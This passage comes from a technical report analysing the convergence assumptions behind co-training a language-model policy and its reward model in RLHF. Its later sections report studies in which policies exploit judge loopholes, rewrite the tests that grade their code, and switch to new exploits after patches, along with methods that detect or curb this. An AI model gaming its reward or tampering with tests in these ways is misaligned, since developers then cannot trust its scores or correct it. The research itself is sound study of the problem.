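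Cui and colleagues instead add a penalty that pushes the critic's scores within each group towards a bell curve with a spread of about 1. The share of low-spread groups fell below 2%, and those that remained contained eight identical answers. However, the penalty changes the critic's best response λ(θ). When the student matches the teacher, the critic should give equally good answers the same score, but the penalty still pushes their scores apart. WGAN-GP has a similar defect, since its penalty keeps the discriminator's slope away from zero.

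Dropping the division removes the jump but can change where training settles. With large groups and pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO raises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average of p, as Bay and Yearick explain. Relative to plain averaging, this gives a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time about 2.3 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but when it can't, the policy that maximises one may not maximise the other. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) includes a bonus for diverse answers. In that setting, with groups of four, the division moved the predicted settling point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695.

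Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. *Plan-R1* (2025) points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. Without the division, a KL weight tuned for GRPO keeps the policy too close to the reference policy. *Plan-R1* compensates by multiplying the advantages by a fixed constant.

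Ge and colleagues interpret normalisation as an adaptive step size that is larger for prompts where the expected reward is flatter. In their experiments, it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training, but made no statistically clear difference to a 7-billion-parameter model.

### How large a step the policy can take

Even with a smooth objective, training can fail if the steps are too large. Suk and Duan construct a case in which every update points in a favourable direction, yet oversized steps drive the success rate to zero. In their analysis, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to answer length and, as the success rate p approaches 1, proportional to the failure rate 1 − p. GRPO's step shrinks more slowly, as √(p(1 − p)), so relative to the safe limit it is about ten times larger at 99% success than at 50%. They suggest this may explain why training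 can stall below 100%. Their runs on a 7-billion-parameter model showed the predicted relationship between accumulated progress and accuracy, but did not test the step-size threshold.

In *OBLR-PO*, Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025) derive a learning rate that falls when noise dominates the gradient, and prove that the average squared gradient shrinks as 1/√T. One of their constants sums a bound over every possible answer, however improbable, so it would be enormous for a language model. They also say GRPO and PPO violate the assumption that the advantage is the reward minus a baseline independent of the sampled answer. Both papers keep the reward function fixed, so neither covers how the policy's update responds to a changing evaluator.

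### Weights that grow for ever

Bounds on a transformer's smoothness hold only while its weights stay bounded, which A6 assumes. Training may not keep them bounded. In the two-answer example, dθ/dt = p(1 − p) is always positive, so θ grows forever, roughly as log t. The weights of a classifier that perfectly separates its training data grow the same way, since larger weights always lower its loss.

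A KL penalty gives the policy a finite target. If the reference policy has θ = 0, the equation becomes

dθ/dt = p(1 − p) · (1 − βθ)

and θ settles at 1/β, or 10 for β = 0.1. But the factor p(1 − p) almost vanishes when θ is large, so the penalty hardly pulls back a policy that has overshot. The usual safeguards provide different kinds of protection:

| Remedy | What it secures | Effect on the limit point |
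|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Bounded weights, if the gradients are bounded | Moves it |
| Projection | Bounded weights in every case | None if the limit lies inside the region, but can add resting points at the edge |
| Gradient clipping | Bounded steps, not bounded weights | None with exact gradients, but can move it when they are noisy |
| Early stopping | Bounded weights, because the run is finite | Replaces it with wherever the run has got to |

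Adding weight decay of strength 0.001 to the two-answer example, without the KL penalty, makes θ settle at about 5.2, where the policy is right 99.5% of the time. With Adam, separate weight decay bounds the weights even if the gradients are unbounded. At Adam's usual averaging factors, m/√v never exceeds about 7.3 in size, so weight decay of strength μ eventually keeps every weight below about 7.3/μ in size.

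Suk and Duan write that weight decay and gradient clipping keep fine-tuning in a bounded region. Clipping alone guarantees this only for a finite run. In the two-answer example, the gradient is at most 1/4, so clipping at 1 never changes it and θ still grows without bound. Clipping can also bias training. If a gradient is −1 in nine batches out of ten and +9 in the tenth, it averages zero and the parameters should stay where they are, but clipping at 1 changes the average to −0.8.

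### Which failures matter

Most of these failures are technical. Developers can replace a kinked activation, a hard clip or a threshold with a smooth approximation, though expert routing is harder to smooth. They can also bound the weights, which shifts the limit slightly.

Dividing by the group's spread is a more fundamental problem when the reward model is co-trained. The constant in the denominator makes the formula continuous, but the policy can still take nearly full-size steps in response to score differences that are mostly noise. Those steps may not shrink as the evaluator's scores for different responses converge. Developers who want to rely on the two-timescale theory should use a fixed scale instead and retune the KL penalty.

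## Checking local convexity: does the evaluator have one stable best response?

Assumption A4 requires that for every fixed policy θ, reward-model training settles at a single point λ(θ), and that this point moves smoothly as the policy changes. The local version of Borkar's theorem requires only one chosen point that attracts nearby weights. λ(θ) is such a point if the reward model's loss is locally convex there, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction of the model's weights.

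The amount of curvature also affects how well the reward model tracks λ(θ). After a small disturbance, the weights return at a rate equal to the curvature in that direction. When the policy moves, λ(θ) moves by an amount inversely proportional to the curvature. With little curvature, the reward model therefore adjusts slowly, and λ(θ) may also move quickly. The bilevel proofs discussed earlier avoid this by assuming a positive minimum curvature everywhere.

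### Why the best fit is rarely unique

Many settings of a network's weights produce the same scores. Suppose a reward model has two weights, u and v, and scores an answer as uv times its length. Only the product affects the loss, so if the best product is 1, then (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all fit equally well, and the minima form a curve. A ReLU network has such curves for every hidden unit, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the scores unchanged. The loss is flat along the curve, so noise can make the weights drift. Weight decay selects the smallest weights on the curve, here (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the local theorem allows separate minima like these.

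Comparisons also leave the overall level of the scores undetermined, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, fix one response's reward at zero to make the solution unique. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* instead penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which keeps rewards centred around zero. This non-uniqueness does little harm to the policy. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the policy's expected gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1.

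Perfectly separable preferences are a more serious problem. If every comparison in the data favours A over B, a larger reward gap always fits better, so the best gap is infinite. This can happen even when people disagree, because a dataset may contain only one comparison of a given pair. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first and second 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. If the first response wins that single comparison, which happens with probability 0.73, the fitted gap is plus infinity. If it loses, the gap is minus infinity, and a policy trained on this reward model without a KL penalty always chooses the third response, whose true reward is 0.

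Their remedy is to update both the model and the labels in each pass through the data, gradually replacing hard labels with the model's predicted probabilities. Rarely compared pairs then have little influence. Stopping early also keeps the gap finite, but it does not give a best response.

### Two responses, one reward gap

A small example shows what happens as the policy improves. A policy writes response A with probability p and response B with probability 1 − p. For each comparison it samples two responses, and people always prefer A to B. The reward model has one parameter w, the score of A minus the score of B. The two samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and only those pairs provide information about w. With weight decay of strength μ, the loss is, up to a constant,

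G(w) = −2p(1 − p) · log σ(w) + (μ/2)w²

Without weight decay, G has no finite minimum. From a start at zero and with p fixed at 0.5, w takes about 300 units of evaluator time to reach 5 and about 44,000 to reach 10. With weight decay, the minimum is where

2p(1 − p) · σ(−w) = μw

and the curvature there is 2p(1 − p) · σ(w) · σ(−w) + μ. For μ = 0.01 this gives:

| p | Pairs that differ | Best-fit gap w | Predicted chance that A beats B | Curvature |
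|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.82 | 94% | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 2.05 | 89% | 0.028 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 0.67 | 66% | 0.014 |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 52% | 0.011 |

The reward model gradually loses what it has learned about people's preferences, even though those preferences never change. As the policy improves, fewer comparisons push w up, while weight decay pulls it down as strongly as before. The evaluator also corrects errors more slowly, taking about 27 units of its own time to remove most of an error at p = 0.5 and about 69 at p = 0.99.

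A timescale ratio that is large enough early in training may therefore become too small later. If the policy's log-odds of writing A rise at a constant speed and τ stays fixed, the evaluator lags about 3.6 times as far behind its best response at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.7, while the gap it is tracking is only a quarter as large. A policy trained with plain gradients would also slow down, because its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), but normalised updates such as GRPO's partly cancel this slowdown.

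Less weight decay widens the best-fit gap but slows the evaluator. With μ = 0.001, the gap at p = 0.99 is 2.12 instead of 0.67, but the evaluator takes about 350 time units to settle instead of 69.

If people prefer A only 80% of the time, the best gap is finite without weight decay. It is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for every p between 0 and 1, so nothing is forgotten as p changes. But the curvature is 0.32p(1 − p), which still falls 25-fold as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

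Adding a second layer makes the result worse. Suppose again that people always prefer A, and write the gap as w = uv, with weight decay of strength 0.01 on both u and v. The best-fit gap is now 3.89 at p = 0.5, but falls to zero at p ≈ 0.99 and stays there for larger p. At that threshold, the two stable responses, u = v = √w and u = v = −√w, merge at the origin. The curvature there is zero in one direction and the best-fit weights change infinitely fast with p, so λ(θ) is not Lipschitz.

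### Games with one free probability per response

Theorists can restore the assumption by changing what is trained. In Nash learning from human feedback (2024), a preference model takes two responses and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. It doesn't score responses individually, so it can represent cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two policies compete to write the preferred response, each with a KL penalty. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the penalties make the payoff strictly concave in one policy's probabilities and strictly convex in the other's, so the game has exactly one equilibrium.

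This argument applies in the tabular setting, where every response to every prompt has its own freely adjustable probability. Suppose a player gets utility u(y) from response y and pays a KL penalty of weight β. Its best policy is then proportional to

reference probability of y × exp(u(y)/β)

This formula always gives one finite answer that changes smoothly with u, so A4 holds by construction. The preference model stays frozen, and the fast player is a rival policy instead of a reward model. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) guarantees convergence without the penalty by using an "optimistic" update that extrapolates from recent payoffs.

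*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* makes the players move in turn. A Leader writes a response, and a Follower reads it and tries to write one that people would prefer. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Majority preferences then form a cycle. The Nash equilibrium without a penalty is a mixture of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. The Stackelberg Leader always writes A, which wins 40% of comparisons against its strongest rival, C, and the Follower replies with C.

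The paper proves that this game has a unique solution when both players have positive KL penalties and the reference policies give every response some probability. Its convergence result is weaker, because only the average of the policies over the run is shown to approach the equilibrium, and the current policies might keep circling it. The paper attributes the difficulty to a lack of strong convexity in the KL divergence, but the divergence's curvature in a probability q is 1/q, which is never below 1. The obstacles are that this curvature grows without limit as q approaches zero, and that the objective weights each of the Follower's replies by how often the Leader writes the response it answers.

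Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, prove convergence of the current policies for a family of games that includes this one. Their algorithm, SMIDA, has a slow Leader with step size a and a fast Follower with step size b. If β_L and β_F are the weights of their KL penalties, the theorem requires

0 < aβ_L < bβ_F ≤ 1

Each update multiplies the Follower's error in log-probability by 1 − bβ_F. It multiplies the Leader's error by 1 − aβ_L and adds a term for the Follower's remaining error. This is linear convergence, meaning that errors shrink by a constant factor per update. With aβ_L = 0.1 and bβ_F = 0.5, 20 updates reduce the Follower's error to about a millionth of its initial size and the bound on the Leader's error to about 12% of its initial value.

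The proof is short because the Follower's best reply, λ(θ) in the report's notation, stays constant as the Leader trains. The Follower sees the Leader's actual response and has separate reply probabilities for each one, so its best reply does not depend on how often the Leader writes that response. Formenti and colleagues note this independence and say that the faster Follower reduces the error in the Leader's costs. The same recursion would converge with a faster Leader, at the slower of the two rates. The theorem therefore gives little evidence about a reward model, whose best fit changes with the answers that the policy writes.

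### From probabilities to network weights

A language model uses shared weights rather than storing a separate probability for every possible response, so improving the reply to one response changes the replies to others. The best compromise depends on which responses the Leader writes most often, so λ(θ) moves again. The Follower also gets little training on responses the Leader rarely writes, much as the two-response reward model gets few useful comparisons from a good policy. An objective that is concave in the probabilities is also generally not concave in the weights, as *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges.

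The practical version departs further from the theory. To save memory, it uses a single network for both roles and instructs it to improve the previous answer when acting as Follower. The timescale ratio becomes a weight on the Follower's part of a combined loss. Because there is only one set of parameters and one learning rate, no fast variable can settle while a slow one stays nearly fixed.

The method still worked well in experiments. The researchers fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 1,000 steps against a fixed preference model. The preference model preferred the Leader's answers to the original model's 73% of the time, and the Follower's 80%. The Nash method scored 72%. The Follower also beat the Leader's answer that it had just read in 60.5% of cases. They then varied the Follower's weight, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps:

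| Follower's weight | Leader, 0.5 billion | Follower, 0.5 billion | Leader, 1.5 billion | Follower, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.806 | 0.720 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.710 | 0.783 | not tested | not tested |

The numbers are preference scores over the original model on validation prompts. For the smaller model, a weight of 5 raised the Follower's score but lowered the Leader's, and a weight of 10 lowered both relative to 5. The larger model at weight 1 had the highest scores, but its policy answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details. These answers scored well because brevity and simplicity were two of the preference model's five criteria. A unique equilibrium would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the frozen evaluator.

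Formenti and colleagues trained two separate 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models in a different game. Five frozen preference models judge each pair of responses. The Follower tries to make the preference models disagree, while the Leader tries to write responses they will agree on whatever the Follower does. The aim is to find comparisons that the preference models get wrong and that people should label.

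The paper gives no convergence theorem for the neural version. Training was very sensitive to the two learning rates and often became unstable, and standard warm-up did not help. Both models therefore started at the same learning rate, and the ratio rose to 2.5 over the first 50 of 500 updates. With the final settings, the tabular formula would imply that the Leader's error takes about 170 million updates to halve. The comparison is loose, because AdamW's learning rate moves weights and the theorem's step size moves log-probabilities, but the tabular rate clearly does not predict how this run behaves.

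Training did increase disagreement. The researchers set a disagreement threshold that 10% of comparisons from the untrained models exceeded, and 33.7% of those from the trained models exceeded it. They then checked a sample against a larger language model that stood in for people. Comparisons that exceeded the threshold and that the preference models got wrong rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all comparisons. However, the overall error rate fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so training made errors easier to find without making them more common. The researchers did not retrain the preference models on these errors, so it remains open whether doing so would make the models more robust.

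The choice of utility also matters. Formenti and colleagues considered rewarding the Follower when the preference models' average prediction is close to 50%. A Follower could maximize this utility by copying the Leader's response. With KL penalties, the game would still have a unique equilibrium, but that equilibrium would be little help in finding where the preference models are wrong.

### When the evaluator is a player

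*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) comes closer to the case of interest, because its evaluator learns during the game. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. A generator takes a correct step of a mathematical solution and tries to introduce an error that the reward model will miss. An algorithm compares the new step with a reference solution to determine whether it is wrong. The reward model gets 1 for a correct judgement and −1 for an incorrect one. The generator gets 1 for an undetected error, 0 for a detected one and −1 if its step is still correct. These payoffs do not sum to a constant, so the game is general-sum.

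Each player also has a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading probability over several actions. The paper first proves that a Nash equilibrium exists. It then claims linear convergence to a unique equilibrium for an optimistic gradient method. Let z contain both players' parameters, η be the learning rate, and F(z) be the gradient of each player's loss with respect to its own parameters. The update is

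zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − η · [2F(zₙ) − F(zₙ₋₁)]

This method uses the change between the last two gradients to predict the next one, which damps cycling. Both players use the same learning rate, so the method does not rely on separate timescales.

The proof needs F to be strongly monotone, meaning that moving from any point to another changes F in a direction that pulls the players back. Juneja and colleagues derive this from regularisation making each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy. That is enough in a zero-sum game that is linear in each player's probabilities, because the players' effects on each other cancel, but in a general-sum game they may not. For example, if the generator can write only one correct step and one incorrect step, how often it writes the correct one affects how much the reward model gains from accepting correct steps, but accepting them does not affect the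 generator's payoff. Strong monotonicity in this case requires the KL and entropy weights to add up to more than about 0.28, and the paper used 0.01 for each. The pair may still converge, but the theorem does not establish it.

The researchers explain in a footnote that even if an equilibrium exists in policies, that does not mean any set of weights achieves it or that gradient training will find it. They add that they do not claim to have found the equilibrium.

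In the experiments, both players started from Llama-3.1-8B and took turns training for five updates while the other stayed frozen. The researchers used the resulting reward model to guide four larger language models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival reward model, though a plain average of their listed scores gives about 2.3. Replacing the optimistic update with an ordinary one reduced accuracy on three benchmarks from 85.2% to 79.2%, and removing the entropy bonus reduced it to 80.9%. These results suggest that both components make the reward model more useful, but they don't measure how far it is from an equilibrium.

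To guard against forgetting, they also took half of the reward model's training data from correct reference steps and half from current and past versions of the generator. In the two-response example, taking half the comparisons from the initial policy with p = 0.5 would raise the gap at p = 0.99 from 0.67 to 2.32 and roughly double the curvature. The reward model would then be fitted to a mixture of policies instead of the current one.

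### Would a weaker condition be enough?

Theorists have a reply to the objection about redundant weights. Networks with far more parameters than they need have whole valleys of equally good minima, so it may be enough for the evaluator to reach the valley quickly. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition expresses this. For some μ > 0, it requires at every w that

½‖∇G(w)‖² ≥ μ · (G(w) − lowest value of G)

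The condition can hold even when the loss has many minima. For example, every point on the curve uv = 1 minimizes the loss ½(uv − 1)², and the condition holds near this curve with μ close to 2 or larger. It fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is above its minimum.

In zero-sum games this works well because all of the evaluator's best responses give the learner the same gradient of Φ, its loss after the evaluator has replied, so it does not matter which one training finds. *Solving Non-Convex Non-Concave Min-Max Games Under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2018) uses this to analyse a nested loop that takes several evaluator steps for each learner step. With exact gradients, the loop needs on the order of (1/ε²) · log(1/ε) gradient evaluations to bring the gradient down to ε. Doan (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, derives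 rates for the continuous-time two-timescale flow when one side or both satisfy the condition. Ha's bounds for noisy training cover the one-sided case. Zeng and colleagues' framework is not limited to zero-sum games, but they use the condition only for the learner.

The closest result for neural networks comes from Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*. They study zero-sum games between two-layer networks whose objective has a hidden convex–concave structure. If the networks are wide enough and start from suitable weights, both sides satisfy the condition with high probability, and alternating gradient steps converge to a Nash equilibrium. They believe this is the first global guarantee for games between two-layer networks. The guarantee doesn't cover transformers or general-sum games.

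When the evaluator is a reward model, the policy's next step depends on which minimum the evaluator's training reaches. Suppose the data compare only short answers. Two reward models may fit the data equally well while one scores long answers high and the other scores them low. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition would ensure that training reaches one of these fits, but it would not determine which one.

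The condition does not solve the problem of separable preferences either. In the two-response example without weight decay, and leaving out the factor 2p(1 − p), the largest μ that satisfies the inequality is about 0.003 at w = 5 and 0.00002 at w = 10, and no positive constant works for every w. When people prefer A 80% of the time, the condition holds near the best gap, but its constant shrinks with p(1 − p). The constant falls 25-fold between p = 0.5 and p = 0.99, and the evaluator's condition number κ rises by the same factor if the other derivatives stay the same size. Ha's global guarantee for zero-sum games requires a ratio on the order of κ², so by that standard the evaluator would have to become about 600 times faster relative to the policy.

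## Checking stationarity: noise, data and labels that change during training

Borkar's theorem lets the training data change as the policy changes, but it requires the update functions h and g to stay the same throughout the run. Developers could in principle distinguish the two kinds of change by restoring both models to last week's parameters and recomputing the average update. If it matches last week's, the functions have not changed, even if the data did in between. Otherwise, something other than θ and w is influencing training, and the theorem does not apply as stated.

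### Which changes the theorem allows

Answers sampled from the current policy pass this test. The evaluator's direction g(θ, w) is an average over answers drawn from the policy with parameters θ, so it already includes the policy's effect on the evaluator's data. A curriculum that picks prompts by the policy's current success rate also passes, because that rate depends only on θ. A curriculum that moves from easy to hard prompts on a preset schedule fails, because the prompts change over time even if θ and w stay the same.

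Labels can change too. In the earlier example where 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fit score gap is 1.39. If revised guidelines lower that share to 60%, the gap falls to 0.41, even if the policy stays the same. Assigning each comparison at random to someone in a fixed pool of annotators only adds noise, but replacing the pool changes g.

| Source of change | Does the theory allow it? | Condition |
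|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers from the current policy | Yes | The answer probabilities change smoothly with θ |
| Reused batches, replay buffers | Yes, as noise with memory | Old data lose their influence |
| Preset prompt curriculum | Not while it is changing | The mix of prompts settles |
| New annotators or guidelines | Not while they are changing | The labelling rule settles |
| Patches to the scoring rules | Not while they continue | The patches stop |
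| Refreshed reference policy | Not in general | The references themselves converge |

A finite number of changes does not affect a theorem about the limit, because after the last change the run is equivalent to a new run from a different starting point. If the number of updates is fixed, a change near the end may leave too few to recover. Changes that never stop but are much slower than the learner can be treated as a third variable on a third timescale. Deb and Bhatnagar's extension covers this case, but the third variable must also settle.

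Refreshing the reference policy shows why this last requirement matters. In the earlier two-answer example with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the policy settles at θ = 10 when the reference is at zero. If developers move the reference to 10, the policy settles at 20, then at 30 after the next refresh, and so on without limit. The penalty does not keep the parameters bounded because it stops pulling the policy back once the reference catches up. Refreshing more slowly only delays this growth.

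The order of prompts can greatly affect a finite run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 coding runs in which the policy could earn full reward by exploiting a loophole. They measured the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half the outputs used the loophole. They built a simulator from a few runs and used it to choose four curricula over the same pool of prompts. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these curricula than with four ordinary orderings. Starting with easy prompts led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives.

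Patching the scoring rules changes h, and the policy may find another exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. The judges sometimes accepted empty answers such as a lone bracket. The researchers repeated two runs, using a rule to block each run's first successful exploit from the start. A different exploit took over in both, and the first takeover came only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

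### Noise with memory

The mixing condition for Markovian noise requires the noise to depend less and less on its starting state over time, so that the long-run average of the updates is the same wherever the noise started.

Suppose training prompts come from two topics, and the topic switches with probability 0.01 at each update. Each topic lasts about 100 updates. The noise averages out, but slowly, so 10,000 updates contain about as much information about the overall mix as 100 independent draws. If the evaluator removes 1% of its error per update, it gets 63% of the way to the best fit for one topic in 100 updates. It would therefore keep refitting to the current topic instead of learning both. Shrinking step sizes eventually solve this, because the evaluator averages over ever longer stretches. With constant step sizes, the noise must stay correlated for much less time than the evaluator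 takes to settle, right from the start.

Mahadevan and colleagues assume one noise process with a unique stationary distribution. When the policy being trained generates the data, that distribution changes with θ, so the convergence guarantee has to come from Karmakar and Bhatnagar's theorem instead.

Reusing a batch for several updates correlates the noise across those updates. The resulting bias fades as the step sizes shrink, because the policy changes less between the first and last use of the batch. A replay buffer, which stores past answers for later training, makes the correlation last longer. If the buffer keeps only the most recent answers, its data are close to on-policy when the policy changes little in the time it takes to replace them.

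If a buffer keeps every answer, its mix of answers changes by a fraction 1/n at update n, like the mix of colours in the urn. The mix is therefore a third variable with step size 1/n. If the learner's step size is n^(−0.9), the buffer changes more slowly than the learner, but only by a factor of four after a million updates. If everything settles, the share of old answers in the buffer shrinks towards zero, and the reward model reaches the same best response as with fresh data. But after 10,000 updates, half the buffer still comes from the first 5,000.

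A language-model agent that takes many turns in an environment can satisfy the mixing condition even though each turn depends on all the earlier ones. The noise is independent from one update to the next if every episode starts from an independently drawn task and a clean copy of the environment, and each update uses complete episodes from the current policy.

The difficulty arises when something persists between episodes, such as a shared code repository or the agent's own notes. Suppose each episode breaks a shared test suite with probability u, and a maintenance job repairs a broken suite with probability 0.001 per episode. In the long run, the suite is broken u/(u + 0.001) of the time. Raising u from 0.0001 to 0.01 raises that share from 9% to 91%, so a small change in the policy can greatly alter its training data. With no repairs, the share jumps from zero to 100% as soon as u is positive,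 and the average update is no longer a continuous function of θ. To rely on the theorem, developers therefore need environments that recover from every state the agent can cause, and that recover quickly compared with how fast the evaluator learns. Live websites and services also change for reasons unrelated to the agent, which is drift rather than noise.

### Reward models fitted to old answers

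A reward model trained on the starting policy's answers is subject to covariate shift as the policy improves, meaning that the inputs change while the rule that links them to labels stays the same. The shift does harm when the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, because its best fit then depends on which answers it is trained on.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore call the usual pipeline statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data does not bring the estimate to the right value. The policy gradient is then generally wrong too, and even unlimited policy training does not remove the error.

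Data from an old policy can make the learner and evaluator converge to the wrong point. In the earlier example, the evaluator w tracks θ and the learner moves until w reaches 1. Suppose half of the evaluator's data always comes from the starting policy at θ = 0. The evaluator's best response becomes θ/2, and the learner stops at θ = 2 instead of 1. This happens even though the update functions are fixed and every assumption of Borkar's theorem still holds.

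The correction reuses the old comparisons but gives each one an importance weight:

weight = (current probability of both answers) / (starting probability of both answers)

This makes the weighted average over old comparisons equal the average over the current policy's answers. Covariate shift does not change the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, so that probability cancels out of the ratio. If the guidelines had changed in the meantime, it would not cancel, and the old labels would be wrong as well as unrepresentative.

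The weights can be very large because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. If the current policy gives each token a 10% higher probability than the starting policy did, a pair of 50-token answers gets a weight of about 14,000. The sampling error in Ackermann and colleagues' bound is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. A largest weight of 14,000 would need about 190 million times as many comparisons as a largest weight of 1 to keep that error the same.

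They limit this by raising the weights to a small power. In the language-model experiments the power is 0.001, which on its own would turn a weight of 14,000 into 1.01. They also cap the weights in most runs. The small power keeps the variance low but brings back nearly all of the bias that the weights are supposed to remove.

In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of people. The researchers retrained a smaller reward model, with weights, after every 100,000 training samples for the policy. They also made the latest policy the new KL reference and reset the critic and the optimiser. The table shows how often the larger model rated each policy's answers above reference answers.

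| Task and policy | PPO or GRPO | DPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

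The first row averages three random seeds, and the others use one. The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries after three stages and by about 3 points on chat. It also did better when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, scoring 70.4% against 57.0%.

It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-seed test on summaries, PPO scored 59.6%. Refreshing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came from the new reference, and the remainder is not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment.

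Retraining the reward model more often made the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because the critic is inaccurate early in each stage, just after it is reset. They recommend training the policy to convergence on each reward model, which makes the policy the faster of the two. They also say that RLHF will not necessarily converge to an optimal policy, even with corrected reward models.

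Developers need to know how large a shift is before they correct for it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) fit a Gaussian to the reward model's internal representations of the starting policy's answers, then count how many new answers are outliers under it, for example at the 1% level. If the Gaussian fits, about 1% of the starting policy's own answers are outliers, so a higher share among new answers indicates a shift. Miao and colleagues interpret outliers as reward hacking because hacked answers were outliers in their experiments, but a new and better kind of answer might also be an outlier.

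### When the policy changes suddenly

A policy's behaviour can change abruptly even when its parameters move steadily. If its log-odds of using some exploit rise at a constant rate, going from 0.01% of answers to 1% takes about as long as going from 1% to 50%. The evaluator's training data therefore changes greatly in the second stage, after a first stage that hardly anyone would notice.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports an experiment that secretly rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using the word "silver". The share of answers containing the word stayed near zero at first, then rose to about half over roughly 20 updates. In a related test with other words, rarer exploits took longer to spread, but they still spread. A word that initially appeared in 1.56% of stories took 18 updates to reach half of them, one that started at 0.31%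 took 45, and one that started at 0.16% had reached 47.7% when training ended at update 100.

Changes can also follow one another quickly. In Wu and Tang (2026), *From Rebound to Remedy*, two small language models could rewrite the tests that graded their code. For about 10 steps, most of their attempts to do this failed. They then switched to solving the problems legitimately until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with a method that worked. The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. In three of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, use of a second exploit rose sharply 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, and the second had replaced the first by the end of training.

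Some exploits spread more slowly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge and found that reward hacking began between steps 68 and 478. In almost all runs, use of the shortcut then rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. They describe the emergence as gradual rather than abrupt. Still, a long period without visible exploitation is poor evidence that the policy will keep changing slowly. In one run reported in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), training reward matched an independent check for about 450 iterations before the two diverged.

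The judges in these experiments were fixed, so none of these jumps counts as drift in h or g. The jumps are also harmless in the limit, because smaller steps spread each one over more updates. At constant learning rates, however, the evaluator may fall far behind. Suppose its best response moves steadily over 20 updates while an exploit spreads. By the end, an evaluator that removes 1% of its error per update has covered only 9% of the distance, while one that removes 20% has covered 75%. Once nearly all answers use the exploit, comparing the policy's own answers with each other also reveals little about it.

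Comparing the policy's answers with human examples avoids that last problem. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator alongside the policy to tell the policy's answers from demonstrations, and multiplied the discriminator's score by the reward from a test. They tried this on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task from Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) in which the policy can tamper with the test. Hacking rose briefly around step 30, then fell to a final rate of 1%, compared with over 96% for policies trained on the test reward without a discriminator, whatever the KL penalty.

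Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise hacked answers once they became common. Another language model wrote the demonstrations, and about 10% of them were hacked, so the examples did not have to be perfect. The result shows that a co-trained evaluator can recover from a sudden change, but not that the learner and evaluator converged. The researchers name non-stationarity as a cause of instability that they reduced through engineering but did not eliminate.

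### Following a moving target

If h and g keep drifting, there is no fixed equilibrium to converge to. The most one can prove is that the parameters stay close to a moving one. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) gives such a bound for a single linear update with a constant step size η. In slightly simplified form, the total squared error over T updates is at most

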